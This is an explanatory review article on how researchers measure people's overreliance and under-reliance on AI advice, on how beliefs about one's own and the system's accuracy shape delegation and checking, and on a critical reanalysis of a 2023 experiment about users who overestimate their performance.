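# Overreliance on AI and users' mistaken beliefs about their own and the system's competence

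## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In a 2023 US federal court case, lawyers filed a brief citing six court cases that did not exist. The citations had been generated by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The lawyers did not know the cases were fake, though a search would have shown it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as evidence that even skilled professionals accept plausible output, especially when they have little time to check it.

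Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which a person rejects correct AI output in favour of their own wrong answer. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the two errors as the misuse and disuse of automation. Both matter because organisations often leave the final decision to a person, such as a doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer who sees a risk score. The hope is that person and system together will be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance. But in many experiments the pair does worse than the system alone, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

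Nobody has a good figure for how common overreliance is in daily life. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that the number of reports involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025. These reports may cover only a small part of what happens. Experiments give firmer numbers, but for narrower settings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice in only 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one.

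Whether a user accepts a system's answer depends on how likely she thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and how serious a mistake would be. She can overestimate or underestimate the system's accuracy as well as her own.

### Reliance, trust and self-knowledge

Reliance is the behaviour of adopting an AI system's answer, or keeping it, as one's own decision. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

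Trust and reliance can easily differ. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available. People also accept AI output to save time or effort. Some may do so to escape responsibility for a decision, a motive that Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) mention in *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Trust questionnaires therefore predict behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Researchers need to observe what people do to find out whether a design that raises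 trust also leads them to accept more wrong answers.

Appropriate reliance usually means accepting each correct answer from the system and rejecting each incorrect one.

Self-confidence is how sure a person is that her answer to a single question is right. Self-assessment is her estimate of her score on a set of tasks, which researchers compare with her actual score. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) subtract the actual number of right answers from the estimated number, so someone who thinks she got five out of six right but got three has a self-assessment of +2. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, in a person or a model. When a well-calibrated forecaster says "80%", she is right about 80% of the time. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who score lowest on a task overestimate their performance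 most. Critics attribute part of this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, to a statistical artefact.

### The two-stage task

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system both say that a scan shows a tumour. Their agreement does not show whether she relied on the system, since she may have spotted the tumour on her own. To measure reliance, researchers ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Psychologists had long used this two-stage task to study advice between people, with a "judge" who decides and an "advisor" who recommends.

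He and colleagues used four-option logic questions. In one, a physician notes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in her country than in two others of similar size, and concludes that people in her country get fewer ulcers. Participants had to pick the statement that most strengthens her argument. The correct answer is that a patient with an ulcer is as likely to get a prescription there as in the other two countries. After choosing, participants saw the question again with the AI's choice beside their own, and could keep their answer or switch.

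Four measures come out of such an experiment:

- **Agreement fraction** = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions
- **Switch fraction** = decisions that the person changed to match the advice ÷ all decisions where the first answer differed from the advice
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right
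- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong

The agreement and switch fractions don't account for whether the person or the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that do, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). A low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means overreliance. Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's advice, because keeping that answer doesn't show whether she relied on herself or the AI, and changing it means she followed neither.

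When a task has more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. These cases count toward the switch fraction but not toward RAIR or RSR.

In two-stage experiments, participants answer before they see the AI's advice, and answering first changes how they treat it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used this order as a remedy for overreliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants judged a defendant's risk of re-arrest before they saw the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Those who answered first came closer to the best overall rate of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to rely on the AI. Two-stage experiments may therefore understate overreliance among people who read the AI's answer before thinking of their own, as most chatbot users do.

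### One hundred cases

Take 100 yes-or-no cases that a person and an AI system have each answered separately.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 45 | 15 |
| **Person wrong** | 25 | 15 |

The AI alone scores 45 + 25 = 70. The person alone scores 45 + 15 = 60. Someone who always sided with whichever was right when the two disagreed would score 45 + 25 + 15 = 85. Choosing between them can't fix the last 15 cases, because both give the same wrong answer. Good or bad reliance can therefore change the score only in the 40 cases where they disagree.

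| Policy | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 25/25 = 1 | 0/15 = 0 | 70 |
| Always keep one's own answer | 60% | 0% | 0/25 = 0 | 15/15 = 1 | 60 |
| Choose perfectly | 85% | 62.5% | 25/25 = 1 | 15/15 = 1 | 85 |

A person who never looks at the advice still agrees with the AI 60% of the time, so the agreement fraction alone is a poor measure of reliance.

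If people keep the answers that the AI confirms, their score is 45 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR. Someone who never gives up a right answer must accept more than 10 of the AI's 25 useful corrections to beat its score of 70. Someone who accepts all 25 needs to reject only one of its 15 harmful suggestions. False beliefs about oneself or the system lower the score by pushing the two ratios below 1.

Real participants fall well short of always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. When the AI's advice came without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%, so participants mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. When the advice came with highlighted words, RAIR rose to 38.87% while RSR hardly changed, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

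### When is an accepted error overreliance?

The person who always follows the AI has an RSR of 0, the worst possible, and counted case by case, she has 15 instances of overreliance. But following the AI gained her 25 right answers and lost her 15, so she scored 10 points higher than she would have using her own judgement. It seems odd to blame her for following a system that is usually better than she is.

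Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance is outcome-graded, meaning that it judges a decision by how the case turned out, which nobody knows at the time. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had bad luck did not choose badly. Similarly, a loan officer might follow an AI's recommendation to approve two identical applications, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, on the same evidence. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should, when unsure, accept the answer of a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and her decision was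 right even if that answer proves to be a rare error.

How useful the expectation is depends largely on the information behind it. If people know only how often they and the system have been right, their best policy is to always follow whichever has been more accurate, and they can then do no better than that party would alone. They can do better by also using details of the case. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there and leave it alone elsewhere.

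Schemmer and colleagues concede that if the AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could spot, then for the best performance one should follow the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. Their measures are for tasks in which many errors are systematic. The main question is therefore whether the wrong answers had some feature that the person could have noticed.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how far the two standards can differ. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, while participants in the group without explanations got 55.5% right alone. They interpreted that group's low RAIR as severe under-reliance. But on those figures, the person was right more often than the AI when the two disagreed. Somebody who knew only the two accuracy rates should have rejected the AI's advice every time, and would have scored higher than the 53.94%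 that participants reached after receiving it.

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded idea into a measure. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own. Next they imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and extracts everything these reveal about who is likelier to be right. The reliance level of that ideal reasoner is the appropriate one. Anyone above it over-relies and anyone below it under-relies. Four scores locate the losses:

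- R₀, the baseline: the better of the person alone and the AI alone
- R, the benchmark: the score of the rational decision-maker
- Rₘ: the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level
- B: the person's actual score

Reliance loss, (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the loss from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases.

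If the hundred cases contain enough clues for an ideal reasoner to pick the right party every time, then R₀ is 70, R is 85, and the appropriate reliance level is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The person who always follows the AI cannot score more than 70 at her reliance level, so her whole shortfall is reliance loss. A colleague who switches in exactly 25 of the 40 disagreements, but accepts 18 useful corrections and 7 harmful ones, scores 45 + 18 + 8 = 71. He relies on the AI exactly as often as he should, so his whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Their scores are almost the same, but she needs to learn that the AI is sometimes worth overruling, while he needs better ways of telling when.

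If the cases give no clue about who is right, the benchmark falls to 70 and the appropriate level rises to 100%. The 15 errors that the first person accepted then don't count as overreliance in this sense.

The distinction has changed the interpretation of at least one influential experiment. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting answers on the wrong questions, so a general reduction in trust would have helped participants little.

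The benchmark is a weakness of the method because, when every case is a unique text, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right given only the clues in that text. Guo and colleagues' upper estimate treats each outcome as fully predictable from the case, which assumes the ideal reasoner knows things that perhaps nobody could know. They checked it against a lower estimate that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held. A limit more relevant to mistaken beliefs is that the framework does not separate discrimination loss caused by misjudging the AI's chance of being right from loss caused by misjudging one's own.

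Counting accepted errors is still the natural way to measure harm, because a client whose lawyer cites an invented case is not helped by the chatbot usually being right. Judging the decision to rely on the chatbot, or choosing a remedy, also requires asking what the person could have known. The lawyers do badly on both standards, because they accepted errors that they could have found with little effort.

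### How far studies differ

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three ways of classifying the same behaviour. Ten studies use the "traditional" view, which is based on the AI's advice and the final decision. Ten use the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The labels for the six most important cases are as follows.

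| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
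| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

These differences change the measured rate of over-reliance. Someone who ignores the AI throughout the hundred cases ends with a wrong answer in 15 of the 30 where the advice is wrong. Under the traditional view, those 15 count as over-reliance, a rate of 50%, even though the AI never influenced the person. Under the appropriateness view, the rate is zero. The rate also depends on the denominator. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of right answers that people gave up by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. For someone who always follows the AI, the result is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, whereas RSR implies 100%.

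An overreliance rate means little unless the reader knows which cases it is a share of. The 40.0% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a share of all cases with wrong advice. The 71.87% that Schemmer and colleagues report is a share of only those wrong-advice cases in which the person started with the right answer, so we would expect it to be higher.

The 22 experiments also share features that limit what they can show. Twenty used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most used questions with a fixed set of answers.

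These measures don't work well for chatbot conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single point at which the user accepts the advice, that people may use one sentence of a reply and ignore the next, and that advice on a career or a relationship often has no right answer to check against. They suggest comparing drafts from before and after the AI's help, recording whether users open the sources, and asking them later whether they achieved what they wanted.

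Even when the task was simply to label claims true or false, participants in a pilot study by Warren and colleagues often read the evidence and paid the AI little attention. The researchers therefore asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The new question measures willingness to depend on the system, but it no longer records which answer the person would have given alone.

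## How beliefs about oneself and the system combine in the decision to rely

The simplest rule for using an AI system is to follow it when one believes it is more accurate than oneself. This is the best policy for someone who knows only the two accuracy rates, but people usually know neither, so they have to compare their beliefs about how accurate they and the system are.

### Trust and self-confidence

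The rule comes from research on industrial automation. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray argued that operators tend to use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to run the process by hand. Lee's 1992 dissertation of the same title describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers, and rated their trust and self-confidence as faults occurred. Self-confidence here means confidence in one's ability to do the task by hand, rather than in a single answer. In the second experiment, a statistical model based on the two ratings and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers. Because of these biases, two operators with the same ratings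 could still make different choices. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and showed that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

Trust is an attitude, whereas the rule compares estimates of accuracy. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, connect the two. In their model, an operator has one belief about the automation's capability and another about her own. Her trust gradually moves toward the first:

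new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × believed capability of the automation + random noise

The operator's self-confidence follows the same formula, using her belief about her own capability. If w is 0.2 and trust is at 50 when the belief jumps to 90, trust rises only to 58 at the next step, ignoring noise. The operator chooses automatic control once her preference for it rises above a threshold, and manual control once it falls below the negative of that threshold. An operator who has changed her mind about the automation may therefore keep using the same mode for a while.

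Newer experiments also support the rule. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that participants managing a simulated warehouse used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. The same relationship appeared when participants had to detect hostile ships. But it is only a tendency, as Patton cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still used it some of the time.

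People's actual skill seems to affect their decision to rely on automation less than how skilled they believe they are. Patton describes two studies, by Riley in 1995 and by de Vries and colleagues in 2003, in which people who performed poorly by hand were no more likely to use the automation than people who performed well. In both studies, self-confidence helped predict use.

### Four errors

A person can overrate or underrate herself, and overrate or underrate the system. The rule predicts a reliance error for each.

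| Mistaken belief | Effect on the choice | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates herself | Keeps her own answer too readily | Under-reliance |
| Underrates herself | Accepts the AI's answer too readily | Overreliance |
| Overrates the system | Accepts the AI's answer too readily | Overreliance |
| Underrates the system | Keeps her own answer too readily | Under-reliance |

These predictions hold if the other belief is correct. When both are wrong, what counts is the difference between the errors:

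believed advantage of the AI = true advantage + overestimate of the AI − overestimate of oneself

In the hundred cases above, the AI gets 70 right and the person gets 60, so the AI's true advantage is 10 points. If the person believes that she is 75% accurate and the AI 70%, she overrates herself by 15 points and wrongly concludes that she is more accurate than the AI. She therefore keeps all her own answers and scores 60 instead of 70. If she overrated herself by only 5 points, she would still follow the AI and score 70.

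If she instead overrates both herself and the AI by 15 points, she believes she is 75% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate. She still thinks the AI is 10 points better, so she still follows it and scores 70. She is as overconfident as before, but this doesn't harm her choice. Predicting whether an overconfident person will rely on an AI too little therefore also requires knowing how accurate she thinks the AI is.

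The two errors that make a person more likely to follow the AI do not lower her accuracy in this example, because following it is already the better policy. They can lower it when she is more accurate than the AI. Suppose she is 70% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate, but she believes the AI is 75% accurate. She follows it and is right 60% of the time instead of 70%. Her accuracy would fall by the same 10 points if she judged the AI correctly but believed that she was only 55% accurate.

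### Which belief counts for more

The rule gives both beliefs equal weight, but people may not. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also found that people often blamed themselves for bad results and so kept relying on an AI that performed poorly.

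*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a larger role for beliefs about the AI. The researchers gave 240 US adults ten questions on each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability to do the task.

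Both ratings predicted the next choice. In a logistic regression that included both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence, on scales from 0 to 1. When participants rated the AI 10 points (0.1) higher, their odds of delegating were about 21% higher, and when they rated themselves 10 points higher, the odds were about 14% lower. If both ratings rose by 10 points, the odds would rise by only about 4%, which is close to what the rule predicts for someone who overrates both equally.

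Belief in the AI was a slightly stronger predictor, but the standard errors were 0.32 and 0.34, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of self-confidence was smaller, at −1.12, when the analysis left out beliefs about the AI. We would expect this if people who rated themselves highly also tended to rate the AI highly, so that each belief partly hid the effect of the other.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with the option of seeing a plan written by GPT-4. Participants asked for it 81% of the time. They were more likely to ask when they were confident in the AI and less likely when they were confident in themselves, and the two associations were almost equally strong (coefficients of 1.64 and −1.68,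 with both kinds of confidence standardised). Giving the two beliefs equal weight therefore seems a reasonable first approximation, although the balance may vary with the task.

### The decision to check

Besides the two options considered so far, a user can check the AI's answer before accepting it. Suppose that an error costs $10, a check costs $1, and a check always repairs the error. A user who believes the AI is 95% accurate expects a check to save her 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, which is less than it costs, so she skips it. If the AI is really 70% accurate, a check saves 0.3 × $10 = $3 on average. Over 100 answers, she loses an average of $300 through errors, whereas checking every answer would have cost her $100.

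The break-even point in this example is 90% accuracy. Anyone who believes the AI does better than that will skip every check. Overrating the AI did no harm in the hundred cases when the only choice was whose answer to use, but it does a lot of harm once checking is possible. The same is true of overrating oneself and the AI equally, which leaves the choice between them unchanged but makes checking the AI's answer seem less worthwhile.

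Beliefs about oneself also affect how valuable a check seems. Someone who expects to find only half of the errors expects half as much benefit from checking, so her break-even point falls to 80%. If she underrates her ability to find errors, she may skip checks that were worth making. She may also check less if she overrates that ability and assumes she would notice any mistake just by reading the answer.

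People's stated reasons for not checking AI output include beliefs about both the system and themselves. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some of those who didn't check said the AI was usually accurate, and others said they didn't use it for anything important. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another respondent usually checked, but said they might not if they knew the subject well enough to judge the answer themselves. These are self-reports, and people may check less than they say.

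Lee's fourth experiment recorded what operators actually monitored. They looked at automation more often when they distrusted it, as the calculation would predict.

### Delegation and verification at work

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, combine the choice of who does a task with the choice of how carefully to check. A worker in their model can do the task herself, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and verify the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. The chance that a delegated task succeeds is:

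AI's accuracy + (AI's error rate × chance that she detects the error × her own accuracy)

A worker deciding whether to rely on an AI system weighs how accurate she thinks she and the system are against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. To save effort, she may reasonably delegate to a system that she knows is less accurate than she is.

In the main numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so success is worth 14 more to her than failure. Doing the task herself raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4. If she cannot spot the AI's errors, she should delegate only when avoiding the effort is worth more than 1.4 to her.

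Huang and colleagues then suppose that the worker believes the AI's accuracy is 0.70 when it is really 0.65. She still thinks she is more accurate than the AI, but she now values that advantage at only 0.7. If the effort of doing the task lowers her payoff by 1, she expects an average of 3.8 from delegating and 3.5 from doing it herself. She therefore delegates, but her average payoff is actually 3.1. Her employer has more at stake, gaining 14 from a success and losing 12 from a failure, and subtracts only 30% of her effort from its payoff. Her decision to delegate lowers the employer's average payoff from 7.2 to 4.9.

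A worker who can spot some errors may check less, or stop checking altogether, if she overestimates the AI's accuracy. If she believes it is 0.70 when it is 0.65, she expects 30 errors in 100 tasks instead of 35, so a given amount of checking seems about a seventh less useful than it is.

Underestimating the AI has more mixed results. Suppose a worker believes the AI's accuracy is 0.60. She can't spot its errors, and the effort of doing the task herself reduces her payoff by 2. She does the work herself and gets a payoff of 2.5, while her employer gets 6.9. If she had judged the AI correctly, she would have delegated, which would have raised her payoff to 3.1 but lowered her employer's to 4.9. The model's main point is that workers can over-delegate without any false belief, because they save the effort while the employer bears much of the loss from errors. An unchecked mistake therefore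 doesn't prove that a worker overestimated the AI.

The payoffs in these examples are illustrative. To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a case as a success only if all 14 diagnostic labels matched those of experts. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. The drop in accuracy was only two cases, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general, but it is the kind of trade-off between effort and accuracy that the model describes.

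### What correct averages leave out

Someone could know exactly how accurate she and the AI each are and still accept many wrong answers. In the hundred cases, she would always follow the AI and so replace 15 of her own right answers with wrong ones. To keep those 15, she would have to recognise the cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, which requires her confidence to match correctness on individual questions.

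Checking also helps less when users can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong. If the AI makes 30 errors in 100 answers and a user checks 40 answers at random, she will find about 12 errors. If she knew where to look, she could find all 30 with the same effort. In the baseline condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with an LLM's help, participants' checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

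Some people check AI output selectively. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This works for errors that look wrong, but many errors don't look wrong. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each of GPT-4's event plans. Only 15% of the plans by participants who asked for the AI's help included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by those who declined it. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But neither participants' confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they included the step.

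## The 2023 experiment on people who overestimate their own performance

If people follow an AI system only when they think it is more accurate than they are, those who overrate themselves should reject too much good advice. He et al. (2023) tested this prediction. They expected the Dunning-Kruger effect to make the problem worst among people who do badly at the task.

### The design

He and colleagues recruited 314 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 249 who passed every attention check. Each participant answered 16 two-stage logic questions like the one about ulcer medicine. They earned £2.50 plus £0.10 for each right answer, so accepting good advice increased their earnings.

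Participants answered a batch of six questions, then a set of four, then a second batch of six. In each batch of six, the researchers set the AI's advice to be right on four questions and wrong on two, an accuracy of 66.7%. After each of these batches, participants estimated how many of the six they had got right and rated their trust in the AI.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 62 or 63 people in each of the four groups. For half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial. After each question, they saw the correct answer and, if they had chosen a different one, an explanation of why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. This was meant to show people that they were worse at the task than they thought. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Half of each group also saw explanations of the AI's advice, which highlighted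 the five phrases with the highest attention weights in a language model.

The highlights did not significantly affect accuracy or reliance, and only 28.3% of the people who saw them rated them positively.

### Under-reliance among overestimators

He and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by comparing their estimates with their actual scores on the first batch. Of the 249 people, 101 had overestimated their score.

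| First batch | Underestimated | Judged accurately | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The main finding is that overestimators relied too little on the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time, while the other groups switched about half the time. On average, overestimators accepted only 27% of the corrections that would have helped them. They scored 0.45, but would have scored 0.67 by always following the AI. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so a questionnaire would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

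The low RSR is harder to explain. Taken at face value, it means that overestimators gave up a right answer 73% of the time when the AI contradicted it. People who overrate themselves would be expected to keep their answers, right or wrong, which would give them a low RAIR and a high RSR.

Overestimators were worse than chance at deciding when to switch to the AI's answer. Someone who switches in a random third of disagreements will, on average, accept a third of the useful corrections (her RAIR) and keep two thirds of her own right answers (her RSR). These two figures add up to 1, as they would at any other rate of random switching. In the experiment, they added up to 1.32 for underestimators, 0.99 for people who judged themselves accurately and 0.54 for overestimators.

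The way He and colleagues calculated RSR may account for part of the shortfall. The AI gave wrong advice on only two questions per batch. Someone who initially got both wrong had no right answer to give up, so their RSR was zero divided by zero. This probably happened more often to overestimators, who had low scores. If the researchers gave such people an RSR of zero, the group's average would be too low. But this could explain the whole shortfall only if about 63% of overestimators had no right answer to give up.

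He and colleagues do not say how they scored people without a relevant case, and their statistics conflict on this point. The p-value for one correlation involving RSR fits a calculation that included all 50 overestimators who took the tutorial, which suggests that people without a relevant case did receive a score, probably zero. But the matching p-value for the 37 underestimators fits a sample of only about 20. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2025) have since published their data and analysis code as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"*, so other researchers can recalculate RSR without these people.

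### How rejecting advice can create an overestimator

He and colleagues do not discuss another possible explanation. They asked participants how many questions they had got right "after receiving AI advice" and compared this estimate with the final score. Someone who rejects good advice lowers her final score. Unless she also lowers her estimate, this alone can make her an overestimator, even if she has a modest opinion of herself.

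In a hypothetical example, four people have the same ability. Working alone, they all get questions 1, 2 and 5 right and questions 3, 4 and 6 wrong. The AI gets questions 1 to 4 right and questions 5 and 6 wrong. On question 6, all four people choose the same wrong answer as the AI. They therefore disagree with it only on questions 3 and 4, where its advice would correct them, and on question 5, where it would mislead them. After seeing the advice, each estimates that she got four questions right.

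| Response to the advice | Final score | Self-assessment | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both corrections, rejects the bad advice | 5 | −1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts all of it | 4 | 0 | 3/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects all of it | 3 | +1 | 0/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects both corrections, accepts the bad advice | 2 | +2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The two overestimators switched less than the others and accepted no useful corrections. All four people had the same ability and gave the same estimate, so an inflated view of themselves does not explain why these two rejected good advice. The four differ only in what they did with the advice, which is the behaviour to be explained.

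The example also explains the puzzling RSR. Bad choices of both kinds lower the final score, so the person who made every choice badly is the most overconfident by this measure. Sorting people by the gap between their estimate and their final score therefore tends to put people with a low RAIR and a low RSR in the overestimating group.

Real participants may raise their estimates when they accept a correction, since they presumably think it improved their scores. The bias disappears if estimates rise as much as scores do, but people usually know their scores only roughly. A single question is also enough to move someone from one group to the next.

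The prediction may still be true. People who overrate themselves may well reject good advice, which would produce the same table. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to estimate their score before they see any advice, and compare the estimate with their unaided answers. He and colleagues report accuracy only for the final answers.

### What the tutorial changed

He and colleagues examined the tutorial's effect on the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions in the first batch and 1.14 in the second, a significant improvement. How their decisions changed depended on whether they had first overestimated or underestimated their score.

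| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Overestimators improved slightly, but none of their gains was significant at the paper's threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers used because they were testing four hypotheses. Underestimators got much worse, with significant drops in accuracy, RAIR and RSR. Average trust in the AI hardly changed, going from 2.996 to 3.016 on a five-point scale.

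He and colleagues assigned the tutorial at random, so the best test of its effect is to compare everyone who took it with everyone who did not. In the second batch, these two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or on any measure of reliance. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, and that the two effects cancelled out.

The researchers offer two explanations for the harm. Underestimators may have learned that they were better than they had thought and begun to overrate themselves relative to the AI. Or they may have seen the AI make mistakes and become less willing to rely on it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The tutorial could easily have made the AI look unreliable, since the AI's advice was wrong on two of the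 four questions.

However, both explanations imply that after the tutorial, underestimators would switch to the AI's answer less often and keep more of their right answers. Instead, they switched just as often as before and gave up more of their right answers. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the underestimators' discrimination got worse while their level of reliance stayed the same. A change in their opinion of their own ability or the AI's does not obviously explain this.

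### Drifting back to the average

Much of the change could have happened without a tutorial, because of regression to the mean. When a score depends partly on luck, people who score unusually high or low tend to score closer to the average next time. Luck matters a lot with only six questions per batch, and people who underestimated their first score will often have done unexpectedly well.

Suppose 80 people are equally good at a task. In every batch, 20 of them score 2 out of 6, 20 score 3, 20 score 4 and 20 score 5, and chance alone decides who gets which score. Everyone always estimates a score of 4. After the first batch, a researcher would count 40 overestimators, who averaged 2.5, and 20 underestimators, who scored 5. In the second batch, chance reshuffles the scores, so we would expect each group to average 3.5.

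| No tutorial, no learning | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimators' accuracy | 42% | 58% |
| Underestimators' accuracy | 83% | 58% |
| Average error in the estimates of both groups | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Overestimators seem to improve, underestimators seem to get worse, and both seem to judge their own performance more accurately. The average error falls because the researcher left out the 20 people whose first estimate was exactly right, and some of the remaining 60 are exactly right by chance in the second batch.

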